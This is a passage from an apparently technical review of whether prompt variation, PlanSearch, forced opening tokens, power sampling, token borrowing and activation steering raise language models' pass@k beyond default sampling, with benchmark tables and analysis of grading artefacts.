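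The gains from the model's own ideas are also less impressive than they look. On HumanEval, the gain is four problems out of 164, and a second batch of default samples could differ from the first by almost as much. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, so uniform random guessing would almost certainly find the right option within 100 attempts. With the default prompt, the model still misses 21.5% of the questions, presumably because it keeps choosing the same wrong options. A prompt that only made the model vary its guesses more would raise coverage without improving its reasoning.

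The majority-voting results support this suspicion. The varied prompts made the right answer to a MATH problem more likely to appear among the samples, but they didn't consistently improve accuracy when Wang and colleagues took the most common answer to each problem. The MBPP result is harder to explain by guessing, since a program has to pass the tests.

The gain also depends on how the prompts differ. With 40 answers per problem, adding ideas relevant to the question helped most, and rephrasing the question helped less. Repeating the question word for word or adding suggestions for baking recipes didn't help and sometimes hurt. When GPT-3.5 supplied the ideas on HumanEval, using one idea for every attempt did noticeably worse than using 50 or 100 different ones. So a large part of the gain comes from trying different approaches, as in the example with prompts A and B.

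Raising the temperature is a simpler way to get more varied samples, and the main experiments used only 0.6. That may have lowered the default prompt's scores, since Chen and colleagues found that a higher temperature was better for pass@100 with one of their models. Wang and colleagues checked this on HumanEval with temperatures from 0 to 1.4, and the best result with the strategy prompts was still 2.6% above the best default result. Temperature therefore doesn't explain the whole gain, although 2.6% of HumanEval is only about four problems.

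It is unclear whether more attempts with the default prompt would have closed the gap, because the comparisons stop at 100. Running that prompt a few thousand times on the problems gained on MBPP would help settle this.

### Searching over plans

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* had introduced a more elaborate way to vary the prompt in 2024. Its method, PlanSearch, has the model write its own hints and then combines them:

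1. The model reads a programming problem and writes three to six observations about it.
2. The program forms every combination of up to two observations, including the empty one. Four observations give 11 combinations.
3. The model uses each combination to derive further observations, which the program combines in the same way.
4. For each resulting combination, the model describes a solution in words. It then assumes that this solution is wrong, criticises it and writes another.
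5. The model turns each description into pseudocode and then into Python.

PlanSearch is a scaffold, since it calls the model many times, but the model sees no test results along the way. Only the text in its prompts changes. The paper also tests a simpler method called IdeaSearch, in which the model describes a solution and a separate call implements it. On LiveCodeBench, the results were:

| Model | Default, 1 attempt | Default, 200 attempts | IdeaSearch, 200 attempts | PlanSearch, 200 attempts |
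|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, going from one default attempt to 200 raised pass@k by 15 points. Replacing those attempts with PlanSearch attempts added another 21. PlanSearch often lowered pass@1, including for this model, because many of its plans are bad, so its advantage appears only after several attempts.

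A PlanSearch attempt generates about 1,428 tokens, compared with 244 for a default attempt, so 200 PlanSearch attempts use as many tokens as about 1,170 default attempts. The paper compares the methods at equal token counts and finds PlanSearch ahead from about 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for about 41 default attempts or seven PlanSearch attempts.

The default curves stop at 200 attempts, so comparisons beyond that require extrapolation. Pass@k often rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of k. If that holds here, 1,170 default attempts would bring Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 61% and GPT-4o to about 67%, still below their PlanSearch results. Matching PlanSearch would take GPT-4o about 6,000 attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 330,000. These estimates are crude, because a small change in the slope changes them greatly, but they suggest that a few hundred more default attempts would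 not be enough to match PlanSearch.

Two details complicate this conclusion. The experiment sampled with top-p set to 0.95, and this truncation may have excluded some solutions that the default prompt could otherwise have reached. PlanSearch attempts also share observations, so they are not independent, and the usual pass@k formula does not strictly apply. Its pass@200 is better understood as the expected coverage of 200 programs chosen from a pool of roughly 300 to 400.

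Another experiment in the paper shows why changing the plan can work better than resampling the code. GPT-4o-mini wrote five solution sketches for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. The success rate for each sketch tended towards either 0% or 100%. Success therefore depended mostly on the sketch, and writing more programs from a wrong sketch was unlikely to help.

As with a forced opening, putting the right idea in the prompt may only reduce the number of attempts needed. If the model comes up with the idea by itself once in 50 tries, it would need about 50 default attempts on average to find it. The experiment left out every problem that GPT-4o-mini had always or never solved, so it doesn't show whether better ideas would help with problems that ordinary sampling never solves.

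The gain almost disappeared for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model trained to think at length before answering. The default already solved 90.8% of the problems, so there was little room for improvement. A model that already considers several approaches within one answer may also gain less from a program that makes it do so. Many newer models reason this way, so the large gains on chat models from 2024 may not carry over to them.

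A simpler way to get variety is to ask the model for a different answer each time. *NoveltyBench* (2025) compares this with resampling the same prompt, paraphrasing it, and adding an instruction to give unusual answers. It measures how varied and useful the answers are rather than whether they are correct, so it can't show whether pass@k rises.

### Prompts that lower performance

Extra instructions can also make a model worse. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested a prompt that told the model to use only the information in the problem and no outside common sense. On 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4o scored 97% with these rules and 93% with a plain request to think step by step, a difference of only four problems. On 1,317 problems, the rules lowered GPT-5's score from 96.36% to 94.00%, a loss of 31 problems, which is unlikely to be chance. Khan attributes the drop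 to GPT-5 following the rules too literally. One reason for caution is that the paper's version name for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, long before OpenAI released the model.

Khan made one attempt per problem at a temperature of 0, so the effect on pass@k is unknown. If the rules made GPT-5 slightly less reliable on every problem, a second attempt would remove most of the loss, since two independent attempts that each succeed 94% of the time both fail only 0.36% of the time. If the rules instead made it misread the same 31 problems almost every time, the loss would persist at large k. Sampling each failed problem 20 times under both prompts would help show which of these happened.

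Sometimes the prompt only stops the verifier from recognising a correct answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small models under several prompts on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For five of the models, asking for step-by-step reasoning appeared to reduce average accuracy from 79.6% to 14.2%. But the scoring program read only the first character of each reply, and the models had begun with words such as "Let" or "First". When Karmakar and Chatterjee had each model add a final answer letter to the same replies, accuracy was 80.8%.

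They also report that accuracy on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, varied by 91.6 points between prompts for one 7-billion-parameter model. Its worst score was therefore at most 8.4% on a task where guessing gets about half right, so the format of the answers is a more likely cause than lost ability. The R1 template's score of zero on MATH500 could partly have a similar cause. Liu and colleagues' scores don't distinguish wrong answers from right ones that the verifier failed to parse, and checking this would require reading the answers, not drawing more samples.

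## Do forced opening words and altered sampling change pass@k?

A prompt changes what a model reads before it answers. Other methods change how it generates the answer, either by supplying the first words or by altering how tokens are sampled. Neither adds a fact or a hint about the problem, and in principle the default model could have written the same answers. If pass@k limits any kind of elicitation in practice, it should limit these two methods.

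Wang and colleagues found that forcing just two tokens can nearly double a base model's accuracy. Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, solves 42% of MATH500 with one attempt per problem. When its answers have to start with a full stop and a blank line (together one token), followed by "Okay", it solves 78%. The prompt ends without a full stop, and the model usually adds one anyway.

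### Finding an opening without the answers

The search for an opening uses 30 training problems and no answer key:

1. A beam search, which keeps only the most probable continuations at each step, collects the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model is most likely to write.
2. The model continues each opening 16 times on each problem.
3. A program extracts the final answers and measures how much they disagree, using the entropy H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a. It is zero when all 16 agree.
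4. The program picks the opening with the lowest average entropy, after discarding any that leave far more attempts without a final answer.

Olmo's answers had an average entropy of 1.46 bits with no forced opening and 0.44 bits with the selected one. Low entropy can also come from repeating the same wrong answer, so Wang and colleagues checked the selection by testing 500 openings on MATH500. The selected opening ranked eighth, 1.1 points behind the best.

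The opening can't have leaked answers, because the search had no access to them and the same two tokens went in front of every problem. The choice of tokens also matters, since pairs drawn at random from the vocabulary scored between 27% and 42%. A prompt optimiser called GEPA was told which answers were right and got suggestions from a second model. It found a nine-token opening that reached only 67%, so someone who had tried only GEPA would have underestimated this model by 11 points.

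### How many default attempts an opening is worth

Olmo succeeds 78% of the time when the selected opening is forced, and it gives that opening a probability of 0.14. By the forced-opening bound, its default success rate must be at least 0.14 × 78%, or 11%. At that rate, about 13 default attempts would have the same chance of at least one success as one attempt with the opening forced. The actual default rate is much higher, at 42%.

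The figure of 13 is calculated as if all problems were alike. Suppose instead that, with the opening, the model always solves 78% of the problems and never solves the rest. The bound then guarantees a default success rate of 14% on the solvable problems, and 13 default attempts are guaranteed to solve only about 67% of the benchmark. The opening's probability can also vary between problems. If it were 0.28 on half of them and almost zero on the others, the bound for the second half would be too close to zero to be useful.

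In practice the default model used this opening more often than 0.14 suggests. The experiments sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and 28% of the default answers on MATH500 began with exactly these two tokens. Sixteen default attempts therefore include four or five of them on average. Forcing the opening on all sixteen should add little, and the pass@16 figures that Wang and colleagues give in an appendix agree:

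| Model and benchmark | One attempt, default | One attempt, forced | Sixteen attempts, default | Sixteen attempts, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 51.9% | 56.6% |
| Olmo-3-32B, AIME 2024 | 32.3% | 42.8% | 82.1% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 93.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
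| SmolLM3-3B, GSM8K | 7.6% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 95.7% |

For Olmo-3-7B on MATH500, a lead of 36 points with one attempt shrinks to 1.4 points with sixteen, so nearly all of the gain came from needing fewer attempts to reach a correct answer.

By contrast, Qwen3-14B writes its selected opening, "Alright" and a comma, only about 4% of the time by default, so sixteen default attempts often don't include it. On AIME 2024 the lead grows from 20 points to 24, or seven problems out of 30. About 400 default attempts would include sixteen that begin with "Alright", so by the same reasoning a default pass@400 should come close to the forced pass@16, though nobody has tested this. That is within the 128 to 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues call realistic. But the low temperature may have made this opening rarer than 4%, and top-p sampling may have removed it on some problems.

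SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, does better with one attempt when its first two tokens are forced than with sixteen default attempts, so default pass@16 didn't limit what forcing those tokens could elicit. As a rough guess, about 30 default attempts would match one forced attempt, and about 450 would match sixteen forced attempts. This estimate assumes that success rates across the problems follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1), fitted to the two default figures.

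The most extreme case is the Allen Institute's RL-trained version of Olmo-3-7B. With a prompt that asks for a boxed answer, it solved 6.3% of GSM8K with one attempt and 32.4% with sixteen. With a forced opening, it solved 71.7% with one attempt and 97.3% with sixteen. By the same estimate, one forced attempt is equivalent to about 1,500 default attempts, though sixteen samples per problem provide very little information about the problems with the lowest success rates.

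Part of that gap may be an artefact of grading. The model had learned in training to write its result after "Answer:", while the grader for the box prompt looks for a box or the words "Final answer", so some of the default failures could be correct answers that the grader missed. Under its training prompt, the model reached a pass@16 of 97.2% with no forced words. Either way, the default pass@16 of 32.4% greatly understated what the model could do.

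### Where the effect comes from

The way Olmo begins its answers explains much of its low default score. More than half of its default answers on MATH500 begin with a full stop and a single new line, and only 25% of those are correct. The next word is often "Answer", followed by a guess. Of the answers that begin with a blank line instead, 72% are correct. Some of that difference could arise because easier problems prompt better openings, but on the 340 problems where both openings occurred, accuracy was still 47 percentage points higher for answers that began with the blank line.

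The link between "Okay" and careful reasoning comes from training. In the data for one of Olmo's later training stages, "Okay" opens 83% of the artificially generated reasoning examples. To test whether this matters, Wang and colleagues repeated that stage on three versions of the data. One was unedited. In the second, "chicken" replaced "okay" everywhere. The third made the same replacement and also put "Okay" in place of the label "Question:" in short question-and-answer texts. These are the resulting scores on MATH500 with one attempt:

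| Training data | No forced opening | "Okay" forced | "Chicken" forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" renamed to "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| Renamed, and "Okay" now marks short questions | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

Retraining changes the weights, so each row is a different model, but comparisons within a row use the same weights. When forced to begin with "Okay", the model in the last row made up a short question and answered that instead, so a researcher who tried only "Okay" would conclude that it can do almost no mathematics. It solves 40% of the problems when forced to begin with "Chicken". Edits to SmolLM3's training data had similar effects, so this isn't specific to Olmo.

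Forced openings do not always help. No opening that Wang and colleagues tried worked on Llama-3.1-8B, where 94% of the default responses contained no final answer that the grader could find. Placing "Okay" at the start of the third paragraph or later lowered Olmo's accuracy below its default. Models with full post-training gained little. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct went from 92.1% to 93.7%, and the version trained to reason at length stayed at about 96.5%. Such models presumably open their answers well already, so the large gains are probably limited to base models and to prompts that suit them badly.

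### "Alright" and "Wait" on harder problems

Most of these benchmarks are easy enough for the default model to catch up within sixteen attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, worked with 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, where Qwen3-4B-Base solves 10% with one attempt and its RL-trained version 19%. They forced words on the base model that the RL-trained model likes to use, and drew 16 answers per problem:

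| Change to the base model | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Begin with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 35.0% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Insert "Re" by a fixed rule | 4.3% | 10.8% |
| Insert both by fixed rules | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| Make "Re" more likely | 8.5% | 24.2% |

Beginning with "Alright" raised pass@16 from 36 problems to 42. The unchanged base model can match that gain with more attempts. In a separate, larger run, it solved 31.0% of the problems with 16 attempts and 43.3% with 64. If coverage rises linearly with the logarithm of k between those points, about 25 default attempts match 16 that begin with "Alright". At k = 1, the opening is worth less than one extra attempt. In the same run, the default model solved 10.3% of the problems with one attempt and 20.8% with four. Each further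 attempt adds less than the one before, so two default attempts must reach at least 13.8%, slightly more than one attempt with "Alright".

For this model and opening word, ordinary pass@k at a modest k is well above what forcing the word achieves. On eight hard problems that the base and RL-trained models had each failed sixteen times, forcing "Alright" gave two correct answers in 128 attempts. That is too few to suggest it made new problems solvable, since a model that fails a problem sixteen times will sometimes solve it on a later try anyway.

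Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect of "Alright" on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-14B. The models differ in size. Zhang and colleagues also used a chat template and cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, about a quarter of the length Wang and colleagues allowed. Any of these could explain the difference.

The rules for "Wait" and "Re" (the start of words such as "Re-examining") copy a pattern in the RL-trained model's answers, which contain "Wait" about 5.7 times each, compared with 0.3 for the base model. One rule inserts "Wait" whenever the base model starts a new section right after a formula, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these interruptions derail sound reasoning. Another rule inserts "Wait" whenever it is among the model's five most likely next tokens. All 282 answers that received six or more such insertions were wrong.

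Even with sixteen attempts per problem, the model solved only 10 of the 120 problems with both rules on, compared with 36 by default, so the rules caused more than a loss of reliability that a few retries would fix. A pass@16 measured under those rules, if treated as a ceiling, would have been far below what the same weights achieve by default.

### How power sampling works

Instead of forcing particular words, one can use power sampling to favour answers that the model itself finds likely. Nobody can draw whole answers in proportion to π(y | x)^α directly, since it would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible answer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which builds a sample by repeated small revisions. They use α = 4 and proceed as follows:

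1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program compares the two versions and keeps the new one with a probability that depends on how likely the model finds each.
4. After ten such revisions, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

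The probability of keeping the new version is

min( 1, [π(new)⁴ · q(old)] / [π(old)⁴ · q(new)] ),

where q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that likely texts also come up more often as rewrites. If the rewrites came from the model at a temperature of 1, q would equal π and the ratio would simplify to (π(new)/π(old))³. A rewrite more likely than the old text would always replace it, and one half as likely would replace it one time in eight.

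With enough revisions, the results follow the power distribution exactly. Ten revisions per block is a compromise that still generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The method uses no verifier or training and outputs a single answer.

Karan and Du report these scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
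| MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA, multiple-choice science questions | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

Power sampling comes close to RL on mathematics, the subject of the RL training, and beats it on programming. But about three quarters of the gain on MATH500 comes from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, and power sampling adds another six points.

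On MATH500, the pass@k curve for power sampling is above the base model's at small k and meets it at large k, while the RL-trained model's curve flattens out below both. On this benchmark, then, power sampling solves the same problems as the base model with fewer samples, as one would expect of a method that only reweights the model's own answers.

### Does power sampling reach new problems?

Zhang and colleagues repeated the method on three base models and compared it with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. This baseline already included part of the benefit of sharpening, so the gains on MATH500 were smaller, between 2.4 and 3.5 points.

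For Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy with one attempt rose from 71.1% under ordinary sampling to 73.5% under power sampling, but coverage with eight attempts fell from 81.6% to 80.0% (from 408 to 400 of the 500 problems). Ten problems were solved only by ordinary sampling and two only by power sampling. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time, which is some evidence of a small real loss. Power sampling could cause such a loss because it moves probability towards the model's most likely answers, which are wrong on some problems.

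Someone with a verifier has little reason to use power sampling here. Karan and Du estimate that, in their settings, one power-sampled answer takes about as much compute as nine ordinary ones. Eight ordinary attempts already include a correct answer for 81.6% of the problems.

On AIME the advantage disappears:

| Model and benchmark | Always the likeliest token | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling |
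|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% |

Each of these benchmarks has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, power sampling beats ordinary sampling in only one of the four rows, and in that row it only matches always choosing the most likely token.

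This could be a failure of the sampler rather than the power distribution it targets. Zhang and colleagues allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens but kept Karan and Du's 16 blocks with ten revisions each. If the blocks were equally long, each had 512 tokens instead of 192, so the same number of revisions had to improve far more text. The share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Models assign high probability to repetitive text, which may be why a method that favors probable text gets stuck in it. Azizi and colleagues' Power-SMC sampler targets the same distribution by extending several answers in parallel, and might not fail in the same way.

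Zhang and colleagues also tried revising only the positions where they expected the base and RL-trained models to differ most. On the 120 AIME problems, this left pass@1 at 9.8% and lowered pass@16 from 30.0% to 24.2%.

### Borrowing another model's tokens

The largest gains in their experiments came from a method that uses a second model. At every step, the program compares the base model's most likely next token with that of its RL-trained version. If the two differ, it uses the RL-trained model's token; otherwise it samples from the base model as usual. The RL-trained model supplies only about 4% of the tokens.

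The following figures for Qwen3-4B come from the larger run on the 120 AIME problems:

| | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| RL-trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The RL-trained model shows the familiar crossing, losing its lead over the base model by k = 256. The mixed method keeps most of the RL-trained model's gain at k = 1 and stays ahead of the base model at every k tested. Its lead over the base model at k = 256 is 5.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7, so the true difference may be zero. Its 6.1-point lead over the RL-trained model is more certain, with an interval from 0.8 to 11.0.

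Pooling whole answers from the two models, with 92% of attempts from the RL-trained model and the rest from the base model, gave the same pass@1 as borrowing tokens but a pass@256 of only 61.5%.

A lead at k = 256 might also disappear at larger k. The base model's coverage rose by nine points between 128 and 256 attempts. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 67.5% after about 400 attempts. Zhang and colleagues could check this, since they drew 512 answers per problem from the base model, but their published curve stops at 256. Some of the base model's coverage probably comes from lucky guesses.

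*ProxyThinker* (2025) takes the difference between the token scores of a small RL-trained model and those of the small model it was trained from, and adds it to the scores of a larger model. This raises the larger model's pass@k at k = 1 but lowers it at larger k, much as RL training does.

Neither method is elicitation on a fixed model in the strict sense. Both leave the base model's weights unchanged but add a second model, trained using thousands of verified answers. Each token borrowed from the second model depends on what it computes about the particular problem. An AIME answer takes about 10 bits to specify, and a response produced this way contains about 250 borrowed tokens. Even at one bit each, those tokens could encode the answer many times over. A forced "Alright" is the same for every problem, so it carries no information about the answer.

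A control experiment supports the view that the RL-trained model's token choices matter. Zhang and colleagues forced the opening word "Alright" and then, wherever the base and RL-trained models disagreed, used the base model's own most likely token. Accuracy with one attempt was 14.7%, not far above the 13.2% from "Alright" alone. Using the RL-trained model's tokens in the same kinds of places gave 18.4%. The base model's uncertainty predicted quite well where the two models would diverge, so the hard part is choosing the right token in those places.

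Still, the borrowed help can be modest. One 2025 AIME problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy an equation. The solutions form two families of 51 and 67 pairs, with one pair in both, so the answer is 117. The base model failed all sixteen attempts, answering 118 in two of them. In one of the mixed answers, the text reached the total of 118, and the base model's most likely next token would have started a new section. The RL-trained model supplied "Wait" instead. The base model then wrote most of the check for overlap, found the shared pair and answered 117. That answer contained 83 other borrowed tokens, so the correction can't be credited to "Wait" alone, but the base model was evidently able to do the check once prompted.

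## Does activation steering change pass@k?

Activation steering changes the internal values a model uses to compute its next token, whereas forced words and borrowed tokens change the text it continues. Without changing base models' weights, researchers have used steering to bring them much closer to their RL-trained versions. But most of these researchers measured the success rate of a single attempt, so their results don't show whether steering solves problems that repeated sampling would miss.

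### How a steering vector works

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its results to it, and the list that leaves the last layer determines the scores for the next token. Activation steering adds another list of the same length, called a steering vector, to the token's list after a chosen layer, usually at every token the model writes.

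One way to find a vector is to run the model on contrasting examples, such as questions answered with and without step-by-step reasoning. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes the calculation as

v = (1/N) × Σ (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the two members of a pair and N is the number of pairs. Steering then replaces the activations x with x + α·v, where α sets the strength. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, (3, 1) with reasoning and (1, 2) without. Then v would be (2, −1), and at α = 0.5 it would turn (0, 4) into (1, 3.5).

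The alternative is to train the vector, starting from zeros or random numbers and adjusting them to make some outcome more likely while the model's weights stay frozen.

### Why steering has no useful cap

The reweighting bound needs a limit, M, on how much more likely any answer can become. A steering vector added after the last layer changes each token's score by a roughly fixed amount. If it raises the score of "To" by 3 and leaves the other scores unchanged, "To" becomes at most e³, or about 20, times as likely at each step. Each "To" in an answer can therefore multiply the whole answer's probability by up to 20. When a vector raises the scores of many common tokens, these factors multiply over hundreds of steps, and M soon becomes too large for the bound to rule anything out.

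That calculation fails when the vector is added at an earlier layer, because the remaining layers transform the changed activations in ways that depend on the text. The same vector can therefore favour different tokens in different places. As with a new prompt, nobody knows a useful value of M in advance.

### A vector can contain the answer

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) trained a separate vector of 768 numbers for each of 256 sentences, to make a small, frozen version of GPT-2 write that sentence. When they added the vectors in the middle layers, even at only the first generation step, the model reproduced sentences of up to 128 tokens almost perfectly.

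At 16 bits per number, a vector holds 12,288 bits, far more than the roughly 2,000 needed to specify 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-2 did less well with shuffled sentences and worst with random tokens, so the vectors must rely partly on what it has learned about English. But they don't depend on it entirely. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on an LSTM, an older type of network, in which vectors reproduced random sequences of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly. The longest of these sequences take about 400 bits to specify, compared with ten for an AIME answer.

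If someone fits a vector to a correct solution and the model then writes that solution, this doesn't show whether the model could have found it without being given the answer. Prefilling the response with the entire solution would have had the same effect. A vector is evidence of ability only if it works on problems that weren't used to fit it.

Sharing vectors across many problems doesn't remove this requirement. One vector for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers adds up to 131,072 numbers, or about 2.1 million bits, while the answers to 8,790 training problems would take only about 88,000 bits at ten bits each.

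### Trained vectors on held-out problems

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer on either GSM8K or MATH. They tested four models on held-out problems from both datasets.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, vectors trained on MATH raised accuracy on held-out MATH problems from 1.5% to 51.4%, while RL on all the weights reached 44.5%. The same vectors raised accuracy on GSM8K from 0.6% to 69.6%, and they can't have stored those answers because they were trained on a different dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, however, RL on all the weights did better than the vectors, reaching 27.4% compared with 22.1%.

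The default scores are suspiciously low, though. With vectors trained on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 73.8% there. If all the problems were equally hard, it would take about 210 default attempts at 0.6% to match one steered attempt. But the verifier accepted an answer only if it was in a box, and the unsteered models may seldom have used one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested three of the same base models on the same benchmarks, with their own prompts and a language model as the grader. Without any steering, the models did far better:

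| Model and benchmark | Unsteered, Sinii and colleagues | Steered, Sinii and colleagues | Unsteered, Venhoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 1.5% | 51.4% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 28.7% | 65.3% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 0.8% | 22.1% | 32.3% |

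On MATH500, two of the three models scored higher without steering in the Venhoff experiment than with steering in the Sinii experiment. The comparison is rough because the two groups sampled differently. Still, much of the gain from the Sinii vectors probably came from getting the models to answer in a form the verifier would accept. A better prompt or a more lenient grader could have produced that part of the gain.

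Sinii and colleagues conclude that the reasoning skills were already present in the base models. This conclusion depends on their stated working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify what a network already contains. However, the GPT-2 and LSTM experiments show that a vector can also carry new information. The vectors also worked on a different dataset, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, but the vectors could still have stored something more general, such as a useful way of setting out a calculation.

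### A vector that mostly writes "To"

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) studied steering vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* by training them for one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector after the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full RL training on six mathematics benchmarks. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the response. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

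The forced-opening bound applies to that part of the gain. If the default model begins with "To" reasonably often, a modest number of default attempts would do as well. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured first word was "Step", and adding it to the prompt worked even better than the vector under greedy decoding, perhaps because the vector kept disturbing later tokens.

Vectors for earlier layers have more complicated effects. The one for Qwen's second-to-last layer also favoured "calculations" over "solution" in one example, which may stop the model from finishing too soon. At a temperature of 1.0, no single vector matched a full set for all the layers, but several did with greedy decoding. The researchers suggest that one vector doesn't reduce the randomness of the next token enough. If so, a lower temperature would also provide part of the full set's advantage, and that part should shrink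 as the number of attempts grows.

They also moved full sets of vectors between related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got worse with vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even though it improved with its own. A vector's failure to improve a model is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the ability, since a different vector may work.

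### Steering a base model at chosen moments

Venhoff and colleagues used a reasoning model to decide when to steer its base model, and towards what. Their method has five steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes its input with a few active features, sorts the sentences in the reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 categories. Categories of this kind include checking an intermediate result and setting a subgoal.
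2. For each category, a program trains a vector that makes the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's next token at points where the two models disagree.
3. As the base model writes a new answer, both models predict each next token. If they agree, the program does nothing.
4. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations and selects a category. The program adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and a small network sets the strength.
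5. The base model chooses the token.

They applied this to nine pairs of models and gave the base model the same prompt with and without steering. These are some of the results on MATH500:

| Base model | How the reasoning model was trained | Base model alone | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 5.9% |
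| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 23.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 12.5% |

Across three benchmarks, including 1,000 held-out MATH problems, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the four RL-trained models. The researchers report an average of 11% for distilled models, but their individual results match that average only if we include a fifth model, trained by both methods. The four distilled models alone average about 8%.

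The gain depends on the vectors. In tests on two of the RL pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, but choosing categories at random cut this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the base model worse than it was without steering.

Venhoff and colleagues infer that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already carry out, whereas distillation teaches new ones. They accept that the low recovery for distilled models could instead mean that the vector training didn't find good vectors. The two Qwen2.5-32B rows make that possibility more plausible. Both use the same weights, but the vectors from the distilled model add 5 points and the other set adds 21. Testing only the first set would have greatly underestimated what steering can do with this base model.

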